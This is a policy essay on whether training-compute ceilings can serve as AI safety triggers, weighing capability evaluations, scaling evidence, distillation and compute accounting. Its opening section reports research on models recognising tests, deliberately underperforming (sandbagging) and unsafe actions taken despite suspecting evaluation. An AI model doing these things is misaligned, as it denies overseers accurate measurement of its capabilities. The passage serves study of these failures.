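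A model that recognises a test does not always change its behaviour. *SayDo* (2026), a safety benchmark that includes models controlling robots, examined hazardous tasks where the model's reasoning was visible. The reasoning suggested that the model suspected a test in 19 per cent of single-turn episodes and 6 per cent of those in which it went on to control the robot step by step. Most of these cases involved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, which acted unsafely in 24 per cent of the episodes where it suspected a test and 39 per cent of the others. Suspicion may not explain the difference, since an obviously dangerous task might prompt both suspicion and restraint. In one episode the model reasoned that it was probably in a simulated evaluation and that refusing might be correct, but still carried out the unsafe instruction.

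Experiments that directly alter models' suspicion of being tested have also produced conflicting results, which *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) reviews. Schoen and colleagues (2025) found that adding or removing thoughts about being tested changed how often models acted covertly, but Knecht and colleagues (2026) found at most small effects on the answers of open-weight reasoning models.

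Most of this evidence concerns how a model tends to behave, whereas a capability trigger depends on what it can do. If a model recognises a test but still performs as well as it can, the test measures its capability accurately. The trigger fails if the model deliberately underperforms, which researchers call sandbagging. According to research summarised in *Below-Chance Blindness* (2026), frontier models can selectively underperform when told to, and some have done so without being told. Methods for detecting sandbagging remain underdeveloped.

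The same paper tried a method that psychologists use to detect faked memory loss. On a test with four options per question, someone who knows nothing should get about 25 answers in 100 right by guessing. A score of 10 would suggest that the person knows the answers and is avoiding them. Small language models told to underperform tended to favor certain answer positions instead of avoiding the correct answers, so the method did not detect them.

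According to *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), models of the time were unlikely to get past even basic monitoring when they sandbagged, but people could deliberately train a model to fail dangerous-capability tests.

Evaluations are therefore much better at showing that a model is dangerous than at showing that it is safe. If a model breaks into a hardened system during a test, it has that ability, whether or not it detected that it was being tested. If it fails, it may have lacked the ability, the testers may not have known how to draw it out, or the model may have held back. MIRI lists poor elicitation among its reasons for doubting evaluations, along with their weak connection to real conditions. A rule that stops development whenever a test finds danger will have good grounds for each stop, but it may miss a dangerous model without anyone noticing.

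The objection about unknown failure modes has the same structure, since testers can look only for dangers they have imagined. A compute ceiling would block a dangerous model even if nobody had foreseen how it could fail, provided that training it required more compute than the ceiling allows.

### Company promises to stop

Companies have tried using capability as a trigger in voluntary safety frameworks. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, and eleven other companies have since adopted similar ones, according to Williams and Freund in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic promised to pause development if its models were about to reach a new capability level and it could not put the required safeguards in place. It dropped that promise in February 2026. One executive, quoted in Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, saw no sense in unilateral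 commitments while "competitors are blazing ahead".

The promise had always been weaker than many readers thought. Williams and Freund point out that a footnote let Anthropic lower its safeguards if competitors did not match them. They also note that Anthropic had a reason not to declare that a model had reached a threshold, because doing so would bring expensive safeguards or even a pause. Anthropic itself acknowledged this problem.

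Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), in force since July, promises delay in a narrower case. The promise applies if Anthropic has, or is about to have, a model that crosses its threshold for automating AI research, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. Anthropic would then delay as needed until it had a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained, or until it no longer believed it had a significant lead. In other cases it says it would "strongly consider" a pause. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* requires safeguards, but not necessarily a halt, when a model reaches the Critical level during development. The safeguards must be enough to minimise the risk at that stage, whether or not the company plans to release the model.

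Pressure from competitors would have undermined a voluntary compute ceiling just as easily, so this history is better evidence about voluntary promises than about capability tests. A fair comparison is between a compute limit and a capability limit that are both set by law. A law that banned further training once a model reached a stated capability would bind competitors too, but developers would still have an incentive to test poorly. A developer that runs its own tests can choose easy ones or make little effort to bring out the model's best performance, and outside testers need time and deep access to do better. Under a compute law, the developer gains by undercounting, but the true total does not depend on how carefully anyone measures it. This is an advantage of using compute as the primary trigger, so long as outsiders can check the count.

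### A necessary input, known in advance

Developers know other quantities besides training compute before training starts. Al Ramiah and colleagues also consider the speed at which chips move data to and from memory and to each other. These speeds help show what a cluster can do in practice, but they are too complex and variable to serve as a clear trigger. A spending limit would be simpler, but the amount of compute it allowed would change with the price of chips, whereas a limit counted in operations would not depend on prices.

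The claim that compute is known in advance largely holds for reinforcement learning. A developer may not know at the start how long it will want to continue training, but it can keep a running total of the compute used and stop at the limit.

The word "necessary" is a bigger problem. Al Ramiah and colleagues correctly call compute essential for training frontier models, but the argument needs the stronger claim that dangerous models require more compute than the ceiling allows. The fourth premise shows that governments could limit compute, but not that any particular limit would keep people safe, which depends on how closely compute corresponds to danger.

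This is why *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler et al., 2024) says compute thresholds should not feed directly into high-stakes decisions. Supporters of a ceiling reply that any more direct measure of risk would come too late for the models that worry them most. Readers will find this persuasive if they accept that the first failure could be irreversible, but have little reason to if they expect a series of recoverable accidents.

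### Driving in fog

Nobody knows how many operations it would take to train a superintelligence, and MIRI argues that this is a reason to set a cautious limit and stop early. In its analogy, a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead, but has almost no idea how far away it is, should slam on the brakes.

Taken literally, the image seems to rule out all training, even runs of 10^24 operations, because it treats ignorance as a reason to brake. MIRI would still allow some training because it thinks the permitted models have value. It wants the world to have the most advanced AI it can without a substantial increase in catastrophic risk, and it thinks a limit set too low would sacrifice a huge amount of benefit.

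The answer is sound, and a simple inequality shows what it commits MIRI to. Let b be the benefit of raising the limit tenfold, q the probability that the danger starts somewhere in that step, and H the harm if it does. Raising the limit is worthwhile when:

**b > q × H**

If, to use invented figures, the step brings benefits worth $1 trillion and the harm would be $1,000 trillion, q has to be below one in a thousand for the step to be worthwhile. At low levels of training compute, q is tiny, because developers have trained many small models and none has caused a catastrophe. Scher and colleagues describe models trained with about 10^22 FLOP as apparently innocuous. A limit of zero would therefore give up useful models for almost no gain in safety.

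The same reasoning also supports a higher limit. Grok 4 took about 5 × 10^26 FLOP and caused no catastrophe either, and MIRI believed that the frontier models of late 2025 were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. A ceiling of 10^24 FLOP would restrict new models to far less compute than Grok 4 used. MIRI wants the lower limit because better methods will make a future model trained with 10^24 FLOP stronger than one trained with the same compute today, and because existing frontier models may already be close to dangerous abilities such as automating AI research. The draft would let people keep using existing models, so a low ceiling would sacrifice only further progress.

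The image also assumes that the driver knows there is a cliff. Someone who doubts that large training runs lead to catastrophe will put q close to zero for every step and treat the fog as a reason to drive slowly. For people who accept the danger, caution is a reason to set the limit too low rather than too high, but it doesn't determine the number. MIRI calls its own choice a gamble that 10^24 operations, with the methods and data available before the agreement, are too few to create a superintelligence.

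### Evaluations as a way to adjust the limit

A fixed compute limit goes out of date as methods improve, so somebody has to revise it. Al Ramiah and colleagues would base the revisions on capability evaluations, though they reject these evaluations as the trigger for a pause.

To adjust the limit, regulators would use a broad set of ability tests and watch for models that match earlier scores with less compute. Suppose the limit is 10^25 and a new model trained with 4 × 10^24 equals the best results that previously took 10^25. Regulators could then lower the limit to 4 × 10^24 to hold capability roughly where it was. They would not need to know what the model might do wrong, whereas if they used tests to trigger a pause, they would have to find every serious danger in a particular model.

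This is consistent with the claim that a limit must bind before training, because the existing limit would allow every model tested. Errors would also matter less. If a trigger misses a dangerous capability, someone can build the model, whereas a somewhat inaccurate efficiency estimate sets the limit somewhat too high, which a margin can absorb. Al Ramiah and colleagues ask for a substantial margin until the science of evaluation improves. The MIRI draft would similarly let the treaty's technical body test new models in secure conditions and use the results to update the thresholds.

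The consistency is only partial, though. If a model holds back on broad tests, progress looks slower than it is and the limit stays too high. Two models with the same average score may also differ greatly in one dangerous skill, so unknown failure modes remain a concern, though a smaller one. The adjustment also preserves whatever level of capability the first limit allowed. If that level was already dangerous, the limit would remain too high even if regulators tracked efficiency perfectly.

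## How well training compute tracks capability and danger

A compute ceiling protects people only if models trained below it are rarely dangerous. That requires more compute to lower a model's loss, lower loss to make the model more capable, and greater capability to make it more dangerous. Researchers have measured the first of these links very well and the second fairly well, but they have almost no data on the third.

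### From compute to loss

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan and colleagues trained language models of many sizes and found that test loss fell smoothly as they added parameters, text and compute. The pattern also holds across developers. Erben and colleagues reproduce Epoch AI's data on 231 language models, in which larger training runs clearly reach lower loss.

Loss also depends on how a developer divides compute between model size and the amount of training text. Many developers train small models on more text than is optimal because small models are cheaper to run. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) corrects for this by converting each model's training compute into the smallest amount that could have reached the same loss. A legal limit would use the raw total, which makes such models look stronger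 than they are.

Scaling laws are least reliable when extended far beyond the data they were fitted to. Hooker (2024), in *On the Limitations of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy*, points out that researchers often fit these laws to fewer than 100 models and that some results have been hard to replicate. A new architecture can also change the curve, as the transformer did for language models. These problems matter little for a developer planning its next training run with a familiar method, but much more for a treaty meant to last for decades.

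### From loss to capability

Scores on capability tests track training compute less closely than loss does. In *Accuracy increases with estimated training compute*, Denain compares compute with scores on GPQA Diamond, a set of very hard science questions. Most models trained with less than 10^24 FLOP did little better than guessing. Above that level, accuracy rose by about 12 percentage points for every tenfold increase in compute. On a set of difficult mathematics problems, it rose by about 17 points, but with much more scatter around the trend.

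Pimpale and colleagues tested how well compute predicts unseen benchmark scores. They sorted 38 language models by release date, fitted their formulas to the older models' scores on six benchmarks, and predicted the scores of the newer ones. When they predicted the scores of all the models, the typical error was about 10 percentage points using pre-training compute alone and about 15 points using release date alone.

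Compute was a less successful predictor for the best models of each period. The researchers predicted scores both directly and in two steps, first estimating a model's general ability and then its score on each benchmark. With their best measure of general ability, forecasts from the release date missed by about 8 points and forecasts from compute by between 10 and 11. Release date reflects better methods as well as larger training runs, while compute measures only the size of the run.

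Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale using 1,324 scores from 38 benchmarks. Their formula is:

**score = σ(α × (C − D))**

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, α sets how quickly scores rise with capability, and σ is an S-shaped curve between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals a benchmark's difficulty scores 50 per cent. The calculation uses no information about compute, so it was a fair test when Ho and colleagues afterwards plotted capability against compute. Capability rose roughly in a straight line with the logarithm of compute:

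**C = k × ln(F) + b**

F is training compute, b is the quality of the method and data, and k is the gain from more compute with the same method. Ho and colleagues estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, with four models in each, and got values from 0.12 to 0.20.

Epoch AI publishes a rescaled version of this measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. At the average value of k, a tenfold increase in compute is worth about 9 points on the index, with a range of about 7 to 11 across the three generations. The conversion is approximate because Epoch AI has updated the index since Ho and colleagues wrote their paper.

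A single number also hides differences between skills. Ho and colleagues found that Claude models did better on a coding benchmark than their overall capability predicted, and worse on one that uses images. Epoch AI reports that individual benchmarks correlate with the overall capability index at between 0.46 and 0.96, with a median of 0.90. Hooker notes that code generation has improved predictably over ten orders of magnitude of compute, while other abilities have improved erratically. A regulator who worries about one skill, such as designing a pathogen, therefore learns less from compute than the overall trend suggests.

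### Small models that beat larger ones

Hooker concludes that compute thresholds are "shortsighted and likely to fail to mitigate risk", because the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changing quickly. Her best-known evidence is a list of small models that outperform large ones. Llama 3 8B, with 8 billion parameters, outperforms Falcon 180B, with 180 billion. Aya 23 8B outperforms BLOOM 176B, though it has only 4.5 per cent as many parameters. On one public leaderboard, the best score by a model with 13 billion parameters or fewer rose from about 39 to 77 per cent in two years. Hooker attributes such gains to cleaner data, better fine-tuning and training on text written by stronger models.

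These examples compare parameter counts, which are only one factor in training compute. A model with 8 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens uses 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP. A model with 180 billion parameters would use the same amount on only 670 billion tokens. A small model and a large one can therefore differ far less in compute than in size. Hooker's first example also has only modest support in Epoch AI's index, where Llama 3 8B scores 116 and Falcon 180B scores 112, with overlapping margins of error.

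Transformer's *Abandon compute thresholds at your peril* gives the standard reply that although small models sometimes beat large ones, the leading language models "have consistently been those trained with the most compute". New dangers should therefore appear first in the largest runs. The article came out soon after Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024, so readers can check the claim against later models.

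The table compares compute estimates with index scores that Epoch AI published in September 2026. DeepSeek built DeepSeek-R1 by training its V3 model to reason. The compute figure for R1 combines Scher and colleagues' estimate for V3 with Erben and colleagues' statement that post-training took about 20 per cent of R1's compute.

| Model | Release | Training compute (FLOP) | Index score |
|---|---|---|---|
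| DeepSeek-V2 | May 2024 | 1.0 × 10^24 | 124.6 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | about 3 × 10^24 | 133.1 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | about 3.8 × 10^24 | 139.7 |
| Llama 3 70B | April 2024 | 6.3 × 10^24 | 122.6 |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 2.1 × 10^25 | 126.2 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | July 2024 | 3.8 × 10^25 | 129.0 |
| GPT-4.5 | February 2025 | 6.4 × 10^25 | 137.6 |
| Grok 3 | February 2025 | 4.6 × 10^26 | 139.1 |
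| Grok 4 | July 2025 | about 5 × 10^26 | 146.9 |

Without R1, the models' order by compute matches their order by score fairly well, with a rank correlation of 0.81, where 1 would be perfect agreement. Including R1 lowers the correlation to 0.55. Nine models are too few for a firm estimate, but R1 stands out because it scored about the same as Grok 3 with roughly 1/120 of the compute. Grok 4 scored almost 8 points higher than Grok 3, although the two used nearly the same amount of compute.

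None of the models from the three largest training runs in the table led the index at release. GPT-4.5 and Grok 3 scored below OpenAI's o1 (142.7), and Grok 4 scored just below o3, within the margin of error. Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025) reports that most of the leading models in the two and a half years after GPT-4 used less than three times its compute. Meta's Llama 4 Behemoth used more and did not clearly beat its rivals.

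GPT-5 is the clearest case against the reply. According to Transformer, each earlier generation of GPT used about 100 times as much compute as the one before, and another such step would have taken GPT-5 to about 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI instead trained it with less compute than GPT-4.5, yet GPT-5 scored 12 points higher. At 9 points per tenfold increase in compute, OpenAI would have needed more than 20 times GPT-4.5's compute to get the same improvement from scale alone.

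Extra pre-training still helped GPT-4.5, but other companies had found cheaper ways to improve their models. In *Pre-training isn't dead, it’s just resting*, tmychow drew a trend through eight Llama 3 models released within eight months and found GPT-4.5 on or above it. That result assumes GPT-4.5 used ten times GPT-4's compute. Epoch AI's figures imply only three times, which would make GPT-4.5 look even better against the trend.

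Estimates of the gap in training compute between GPT-4.5 and smaller models vary widely. *How to update if pre-training is dead*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts the pre-training of Kimi K2 and a later version of R1 at about 3 × 10^24 FLOP, or 100 to 200 times less than GPT-4.5. With Epoch AI's figure for GPT-4.5, the gap is about 20-fold. Kimi K2 and the later R1 both score higher than GPT-4.5 on the index, and Kimi K2 is not a reasoning model.

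The pattern continued in 2026. Every 2026 Claude model in Epoch AI's September data scores at least 5 points above Grok 4, although most of Anthropic's models from that year used less than a fifth of Grok 4's training compute.

A weaker version of Transformer's claim fits this evidence better. The leading models have usually come from companies able to train on a very large scale, and where estimates exist, their runs were often within about a factor of ten of the largest. Close competitors have sometimes used a hundredth as much. That is good enough for Transformer's purpose of deciding which models regulators should test. The article calls it foolish to let compute alone decide whether a company may release a model, so it offers little support for a ban on training. *NeurIPS should lead scientific consensus on AI policy* (Bommasani, 2025) finds no settled scientific view even on using compute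 to choose which models to test. Some researchers favour compute thresholds, others reject them, and others would accept them only alongside closer measures of risk.

### Reinforcement learning

Before September 2024, developers typically used about 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training. They then learned to use reinforcement learning to make models reason at length before answering. Epoch AI estimates that these methods can cut the pre-training compute needed for a given level of performance roughly tenfold. In its example, a developer spending $2 million on post-training could cut its pre-training spending from $200 million to $20 million and get the same performance.

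OpenAI could have applied the new methods to a model as large as GPT-4.5, but that would have taken more experiments, more training data and more time than it had. It used a smaller model instead, and the final training run took less compute than GPT-4.5's. Total compute for developing GPT-5 was probably still higher than for GPT-4.5, because OpenAI's spending on research compute rose from about $5 billion in 2024 to a projected $9 billion in 2025. A limit on the final run would not have counted that research compute.

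The reasoning post-training that turned DeepSeek's V3 into R1 added about a quarter to V3's training compute and raised the index score by 6.6 points. Without a change of method, DeepSeek would have needed about five times the compute for the same gain.

A law that counts all training compute, as California's does, and not only pre-training, avoids part of this problem. Epoch AI cites an estimate that developers could increase post-training compute tenfold every four months. At that rate, post-training compute that started at 1 per cent of pre-training compute would equal it after eight months, and further increases would noticeably raise the total. But counting every operation equally still understates the effect of reasoning training, because an operation of reasoning training can currently improve a model more than an operation of pre-training.

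### A separate limit on post-training

A separate, much lower limit on post-training, like the 10^23 FLOP in the MIRI draft, would give post-training operations more weight. That limit would have prohibited R1's reasoning training, which took about 7.5 × 10^23 FLOP.

The same compute limit allows much less training on a large model than on a small one. Erben and colleagues estimate that ordinary fine-tuning of Llama 3.1 405B on example answers took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, only 1 per cent of its pre-training compute. A limit of 10^23 FLOP would also have made that routine work illegal. A model that uses 37 billion parameters per token, like R1, could be trained much more within the limit. Reinforcement learning takes 2 FLOP per parameter for each token the model writes in an attempt, and another 6 to learn from that token. With 10^23 FLOP, the model could write and learn from about 340 billion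 tokens, or 34 million attempts of 10,000 tokens each.

Targeted training can also achieve a lot with very little compute. In a study that Erben and colleagues describe, fine-tuning raised a 1.3-billion-parameter model's accuracy on school mathematics problems from 45 to 68 per cent, using about 2 per cent as much compute as the original training. Small models still seem less flexible than larger ones outside the subjects they were fine-tuned on, but someone who wants one dangerous skill may not need that flexibility.

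A post-training limit can therefore stop large-scale reinforcement learning on existing models. It is much less effective against careful training for a narrow purpose, and developers will achieve more within the same limit as methods improve. It has no effect on what people do with a model after training.

### Distillation

In distillation, a developer trains a small "student" model on the output of a stronger "teacher". The student can acquire abilities that the teacher needed a huge training run to learn. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate of algorithmic progress because the compute in a student's final training run can greatly understate the compute that produced its abilities.

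Suppose a teacher model that took 10^26 FLOP to train, and that uses 100 billion parameters per token, writes a trillion tokens of worked solutions. Writing them takes 2 × 10^23 FLOP. Training a student model with 8 billion parameters on those solutions takes another 4.8 × 10^22 FLOP, about one two-thousandth of the compute used to train the teacher. Under a rule that counts only the student's training compute, the student would be classed as a minor project.

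Distillation is a stronger objection to a threshold in one country than to a worldwide ceiling. Student models learn from teacher models, so a ceiling that prevents anyone from training stronger teachers also limits what new students can learn. Existing teachers are still a problem, because the MIRI draft would leave them in use and a developer could use one to generate training text for a new model below the ceiling.

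### Longer reasoning at inference

A finished model can also do better if its user lets it reason for longer, try a problem many times, or work through a scaffold, which is software that gives the model tools and organises its work. Pimpale and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet a simple scaffold and tested it on SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software problems. The model solved about 33 per cent of them, compared with 62 per cent using the best public scaffold. Some of the difference came from instructions written specially for the benchmark rather than from extra inference, but none of it required more training compute.

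Repeated attempts help most when someone can check the answers cheaply. If a model succeeds with probability p on each independent attempt, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

**1 − (1 − p)^n**

If attempts are independent, a model that succeeds at a task 1 per cent of the time has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once in 100 attempts and a 99 per cent chance in 500. Real attempts are rarely independent, since a model tends to repeat its mistakes. Even so, using more compute at inference to make more attempts will probably add more to some dangers than to others. A hacker can find out at once whether an attack works on a test copy of a system, while someone trying to make a pathogen would have to run a slow and costly laboratory experiment after every attempt.

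*Beyond Training* (Ansari, September 2026) examined the EU AI Act, the revoked American executive order and Britain's emerging voluntary code, and found that none of them covers inference. The comparison leaves out the newer laws in California and New York, but their definitions of a frontier model also depend on training compute. Ansari says that a capability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers in a single pass may take only 10^24 in one that makes heavy use of inference, though these figures are illustrative and not measured.

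Adding inference compute to the training total, as Aguirre's proposed cap does, hardly makes the total a better guide to capability. The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example took 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP to train. Answering a problem once in 1,000 tokens uses 1.4 × 10^14 FLOP, while making a thousand attempts of 10,000 tokens each uses 1.4 × 10^18. The thousand attempts use 10,000 times as much compute and may produce a far better result, yet they add less than a millionth to the total.

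Regulators would have to govern inference directly. Ansari assessed 20 ways to monitor, verify or restrict it and found that 15 build on technology already in commercial use. None was adequate against a capable state running its own models. Measures that depend on cloud companies also stop working once people can download a model and run it themselves. Ansari still considers training thresholds useful for finding the models that need attention.

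### From capability to harm

Hooker cites evidence that larger models tend to produce more toxic text and are more likely to memorise rare passages, which can leak private information. But both effects appear in models trained with far less than 10^25 FLOP, and neither is the kind of catastrophe a compute limit is meant to prevent. No such catastrophe is on record, so researchers cannot plot its likelihood against compute or capability.

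Capability and danger can also change independently. Hooker gives the example of two models trained with the same compute, one of which is much safer to release because only it has had safety training. After the Hugging Face breach, OpenAI isolated and monitored its unreleased models, which reduced the danger from them without making them less capable. Erben and colleagues note that a once-risky model may also become less risky as society adapts and other AI systems help defend against it.

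Errors build up at each step from compute to loss, capability and harm. Suppose, for illustration, that the correlation is 0.95 between compute and loss, 0.8 between loss and capability, and 0.4 between capability and harm. If the errors at each step are independent, the correlation between compute and harm is the product of the three, about 0.3. A weak correlation between capability and harm would therefore make compute a poor predictor of harm, however accurate the scaling laws were.

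For a ceiling to work, low training compute must rule out the worst harm, but compute need not predict harm across all models. Low capability can help rule out that harm, because a model that cannot write a working attack cannot carry one out, whoever controls it and however badly its developer has guarded it. Falcon 180B, which performed poorly despite using a lot of compute, therefore doesn't weaken the argument for a ceiling, but R1 does because it reached a high level of capability with little compute.

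### A biology model, a Go program and a multilingual model

Biology models are a hard test for compute limits because they need much less compute than general language models. President Biden's executive order set a lower reporting threshold of 10^23 operations for models trained mainly on biological sequence data. One protein model, xTrimoPGLM, used about six times that much, and many others came within a factor of ten of the threshold. Hooker found no sign that these models were decidedly more dangerous than earlier ones, so the threshold flagged apparently harmless work. A ceiling of 10^24 would have permitted xTrimoPGLM, but it would also permit a dangerous model trained with the same amount of compute.

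A special threshold for biology also needs a definition of a biology model. If the definition requires biological sequences to make up most of the training data, a developer could keep them just below half and be subject only to the much higher general threshold. Galactica-120B, a general science model, can work with biological sequences although they were not its main training data.

A narrow system can use a great deal of compute and pose no catastrophic risk. DeepMind's AlphaGo Zero learned the board game Go by playing against itself. For each move, it spent about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP searching through possible continuations and only about 10^11 learning from the result, according to Erben and colleagues. A larger program of the same kind could exceed any compute limit and still only play Go. Similarly, a weather model trained with 10^25 FLOP, ten times what the MIRI draft allows, would still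 only forecast the weather. The EU avoids this problem by applying its threshold only to general-purpose models, and the MIRI draft allows exemptions for activities that its technical body considers safe. Both approaches require someone to judge what the system does, since that can't be determined from the amount of compute used to train it.

Multilingual models are harder to exempt because they are general-purpose. Hooker notes that a model needs more compute for each additional language to perform equally well in all of them. Two models could be equally capable in English and equally dangerous, yet only the one that also supports fifty other languages would exceed the limit.

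### Which errors matter

If regulators use compute for screening, one false alarm does little harm, but too many would leave them unable to examine each flagged model properly. Erben and colleagues recommended raising the EU's threshold to 10^26 partly for this reason. Missing a model is worse, but regulators can correct that error if, like the European Commission, they have the power to designate models below the threshold.

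If a compute limit prohibits training, a harmless model above the limit is never built, so no later test can show that blocking it was a mistake. Wrongly flagging the large scientific model or the multilingual model is therefore a major problem if the limit is a ceiling, though only a minor one if it is used for screening.

A missed model is dangerous under either rule, but a ceiling can make one more likely. Companies that may not train larger models will put their money into reinforcement learning, distillation and longer reasoning, and compute measures the gains from these worst. A ceiling therefore needs either testing of models below it, as the MIRI draft requires for its monitored runs, or a wide safety margin. Judging by R1, a ceiling would have had to be below 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to prevent anyone from reaching Grok 3's level of capability in early 2025, which is less than a hundredth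 of the compute xAI used.

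## Whether training compute can be counted and verified

Al Ramiah and colleagues favour compute as a trigger partly because it "offers strong objectivity". For a ceiling, objectivity requires that two people with the same records get the same total, and that an outsider can check the total without trusting the developer. Lawmakers can make the totals agree by writing careful rules. Outside checks are harder because they depend on knowing where the world's AI chips are and how they are being used.

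### What the counting rules settle

The Frontier Model Forum has published principles for counting training compute. Erben and colleagues proposed a fuller set in their Joint Research Centre study, and the European Commission (2025) adopted its own in guidelines on the AI Act. All three wrote their principles for laws that screen models rather than for a ban.

They agree to count every operation equally whatever the number format, since the format makes little difference to how capable the model becomes. An H100 chip performs about 10^15 operations per second in 16-bit format and twice as many in 8-bit format. A developer who switches to 8-bit reaches a compute limit in half the time but gets no extra operations. An outsider who estimates the total from the chips used and the dates of training still needs to know the format, or the estimate could be wrong by a factor of two. If a developer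 mixes formats and nobody can tell how much of the training used each one, Erben and colleagues would assume it all used the fastest, which may overstate the total.

All three also leave out failed runs and discarded versions of a model, a large exclusion because experiments take up most of a big developer's research compute. Suppose a developer trains ten versions of a model with 9 × 10^23 FLOP each and releases the best. It has used 9 × 10^24 FLOP but has complied with a ceiling of 10^24. Excluding the discarded versions is reasonable if the ceiling is meant to limit how strong any one model can be, but much less so if it is meant to slow research. The Commission also exempts compute that improves a model "only through lessons learnt by humans", so it is unclear whether the compute counts when an AI agent runs the experiment and applies the lesson.

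Only the parameters a model uses for each token count toward its training compute. The trillion-parameter model described earlier uses 50 billion per token, so an outsider who knew only its full size would overestimate its compute 20-fold.

Some error remains even when everyone follows the same rules. Erben and colleagues report that the standard formula gives 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1 405B, while a detailed calculation gives 4.06 × 10^25. Across 23 models, estimates from parameters and estimates from chips differed by a factor of 1.4 on average. They recommend averaging the two. Their main text uses the geometric mean and their annex uses the harmonic mean, but when the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the choice changes the result by less than 2 per cent.

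The European Commission accepts an estimate if the developer judges that its error is no more than 30 per cent of the reported figure. Under a ceiling of 10^24, a developer could report 9 × 10^23 in good faith and have used 1.17 × 10^24. A treaty would have to specify whether developers must leave a margin for that error, for instance by stopping when their estimate reaches 7.7 × 10^23. The error can determine whether a developer has broken the law, though it hardly affects the danger, since 30 per cent more compute adds only about one point on Epoch AI's capability index.

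### Where two honest counts differ

The rules diverge on compute that contributes to a model indirectly.

| Compute used for | Frontier Model Forum | Erben and colleagues | European Commission |
|---|---|---|---|
| Generating reusable training text | No rule | Left out | Counted unless the text is public |
| Training the teacher model in distillation | No rule | Left out | Left out |
| Separately trained models built into one mixture of experts | All counted if trained further together | Only the largest counted | All counted |

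The most practical dispute is over synthetic data, which is text written by AI models. Erben and colleagues leave out the compute used to generate it if other developers could reuse the text, just as nobody counts the effort that went into a human-written dataset. They admit that this is hard to reconcile with the AI Act, whose preamble lists synthetic data generation among the activities to count. The Commission counts this compute, including compute for samples the developer discards, but exempts publicly available text.

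The 70-billion-parameter model from the earlier worked example needed 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP. Its developer might then train it further on the best tenth of 30 trillion tokens generated by another model of the same size. Generating the text would take 4.2 × 10^24 FLOP, and training on the selected tenth would take 1.3 × 10^24. Erben and colleagues would put the total at 7.6 × 10^24, while the Commission would put it at 1.2 × 10^25, above the EU's threshold. If the developer published all the generated text, the Commission's total would also fall to 7.6 × 10^24, although the model would be the same.

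In reinforcement learning, a model also writes text and then learns from it. Erben and colleagues count the compute used to write this text because the text depends on the model's current state and would be of little use to anyone else. Whether generating text counts therefore depends on who could reuse it, and developers and regulators could reasonably disagree about that.

The gap between counts can be larger when a developer combines models. If a developer trains ten models with 10^25 FLOP each and combines them into one mixture of experts, Erben and colleagues would count 10^25, the compute of the largest model. They acknowledge that developers could use this rule to hide compute. The Commission would count 10^26, and so would the Frontier Model Forum if the developer then trained the combined model as a whole.

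Unusual number formats could cause an even bigger dispute. In an experimental design called BitNet, most multiplications become simple additions on one-bit numbers. Erben and colleagues suggest replacing the factor of 6 in the usual formula with as little as 0.16, which would cut the 70-billion-parameter model's total from 6.3 × 10^24 to 1.7 × 10^23. But they derive the 0.16 from energy use. Counting each addition as one operation, in line with the study's own principle of equal treatment, would give a much higher total.

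The EU's guidelines treat fine-tuning differently depending on who does it. Later training by the original developer counts as part of the same model, according to Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025), a law firm's comparison of the draft and final guidelines. The European Commission's *General FAQ* states that another company that modifies the model takes on a provider's duties only if it uses more than a third of the original training compute. If the company cannot know or estimate the original compute, the threshold is a third of 10^25 FLOP for a model with systemic risk and a third of 10^23 FLOP for other general-purpose models, according to Slaughter and May's *Long awaited GPAI guidelines published ahead of 2 August deadline*.

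The reasoning training that turned DeepSeek-V3 into R1 added about a quarter to V3's compute. If a different company had done that training, it would have stayed below the one-third line despite the large gain in capability. Three companies could also modify a model in turn, each adding 30 per cent of the original compute, and nearly double the total without any of them crossing the line. To close this gap, a ceiling on total compute would have to require a record of past training to accompany every model.

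Compute is still usable despite these disputes. Al Ramiah and colleagues compare compute limits to a tax code. Taxable income also depends on rules about what to include, but auditors can check a tax return once those rules are fixed. However, a developer close to a ceiling would have a strong incentive to move work into any category the rules exempt, and Erben and colleagues warn that every definition creates such an incentive.

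### What regulators can check now

Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, found that the EU's rules and the revoked American executive order both relied on figures that developers reported and included no independent technical way to confirm them.

Erben and colleagues would require developers to report both a chip-based and a parameter-based estimate, and treat an implausible mismatch, such as a factor of more than ten, as evidence of a violation. This check may catch crude under-reporting in a screening regime, but it is far too loose to enforce a ceiling, since a developer could declare 10^24 FLOP, use 5 × 10^24 and pass. They also suggest investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute, but this would also flag honest developers who train efficiently.

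Cloud companies have better evidence because their billing records already show which chips a customer uses, for how long and with what network connections. Ansari rates these records as usable today. Software trained on such data recognised AI training with 95 per cent accuracy, though nobody has systematically tested it on customers who try to mislead it. The records don't cover companies that own their chips, and a cloud company may belong to the same group as the developer it is supposed to check. The EU also has a jurisdiction problem, because about 75 per cent of data centres are outside Europe.

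Electricity use provides another rough check. If the whole facility draws about 1 kilowatt per H100, a training run of 10^24 FLOP at 40 per cent utilisation uses about 700 megawatt-hours. A meter reading could expose a declaration that was wrong by a factor of ten, but could not distinguish AI training from a climate simulation.

### Following the chips

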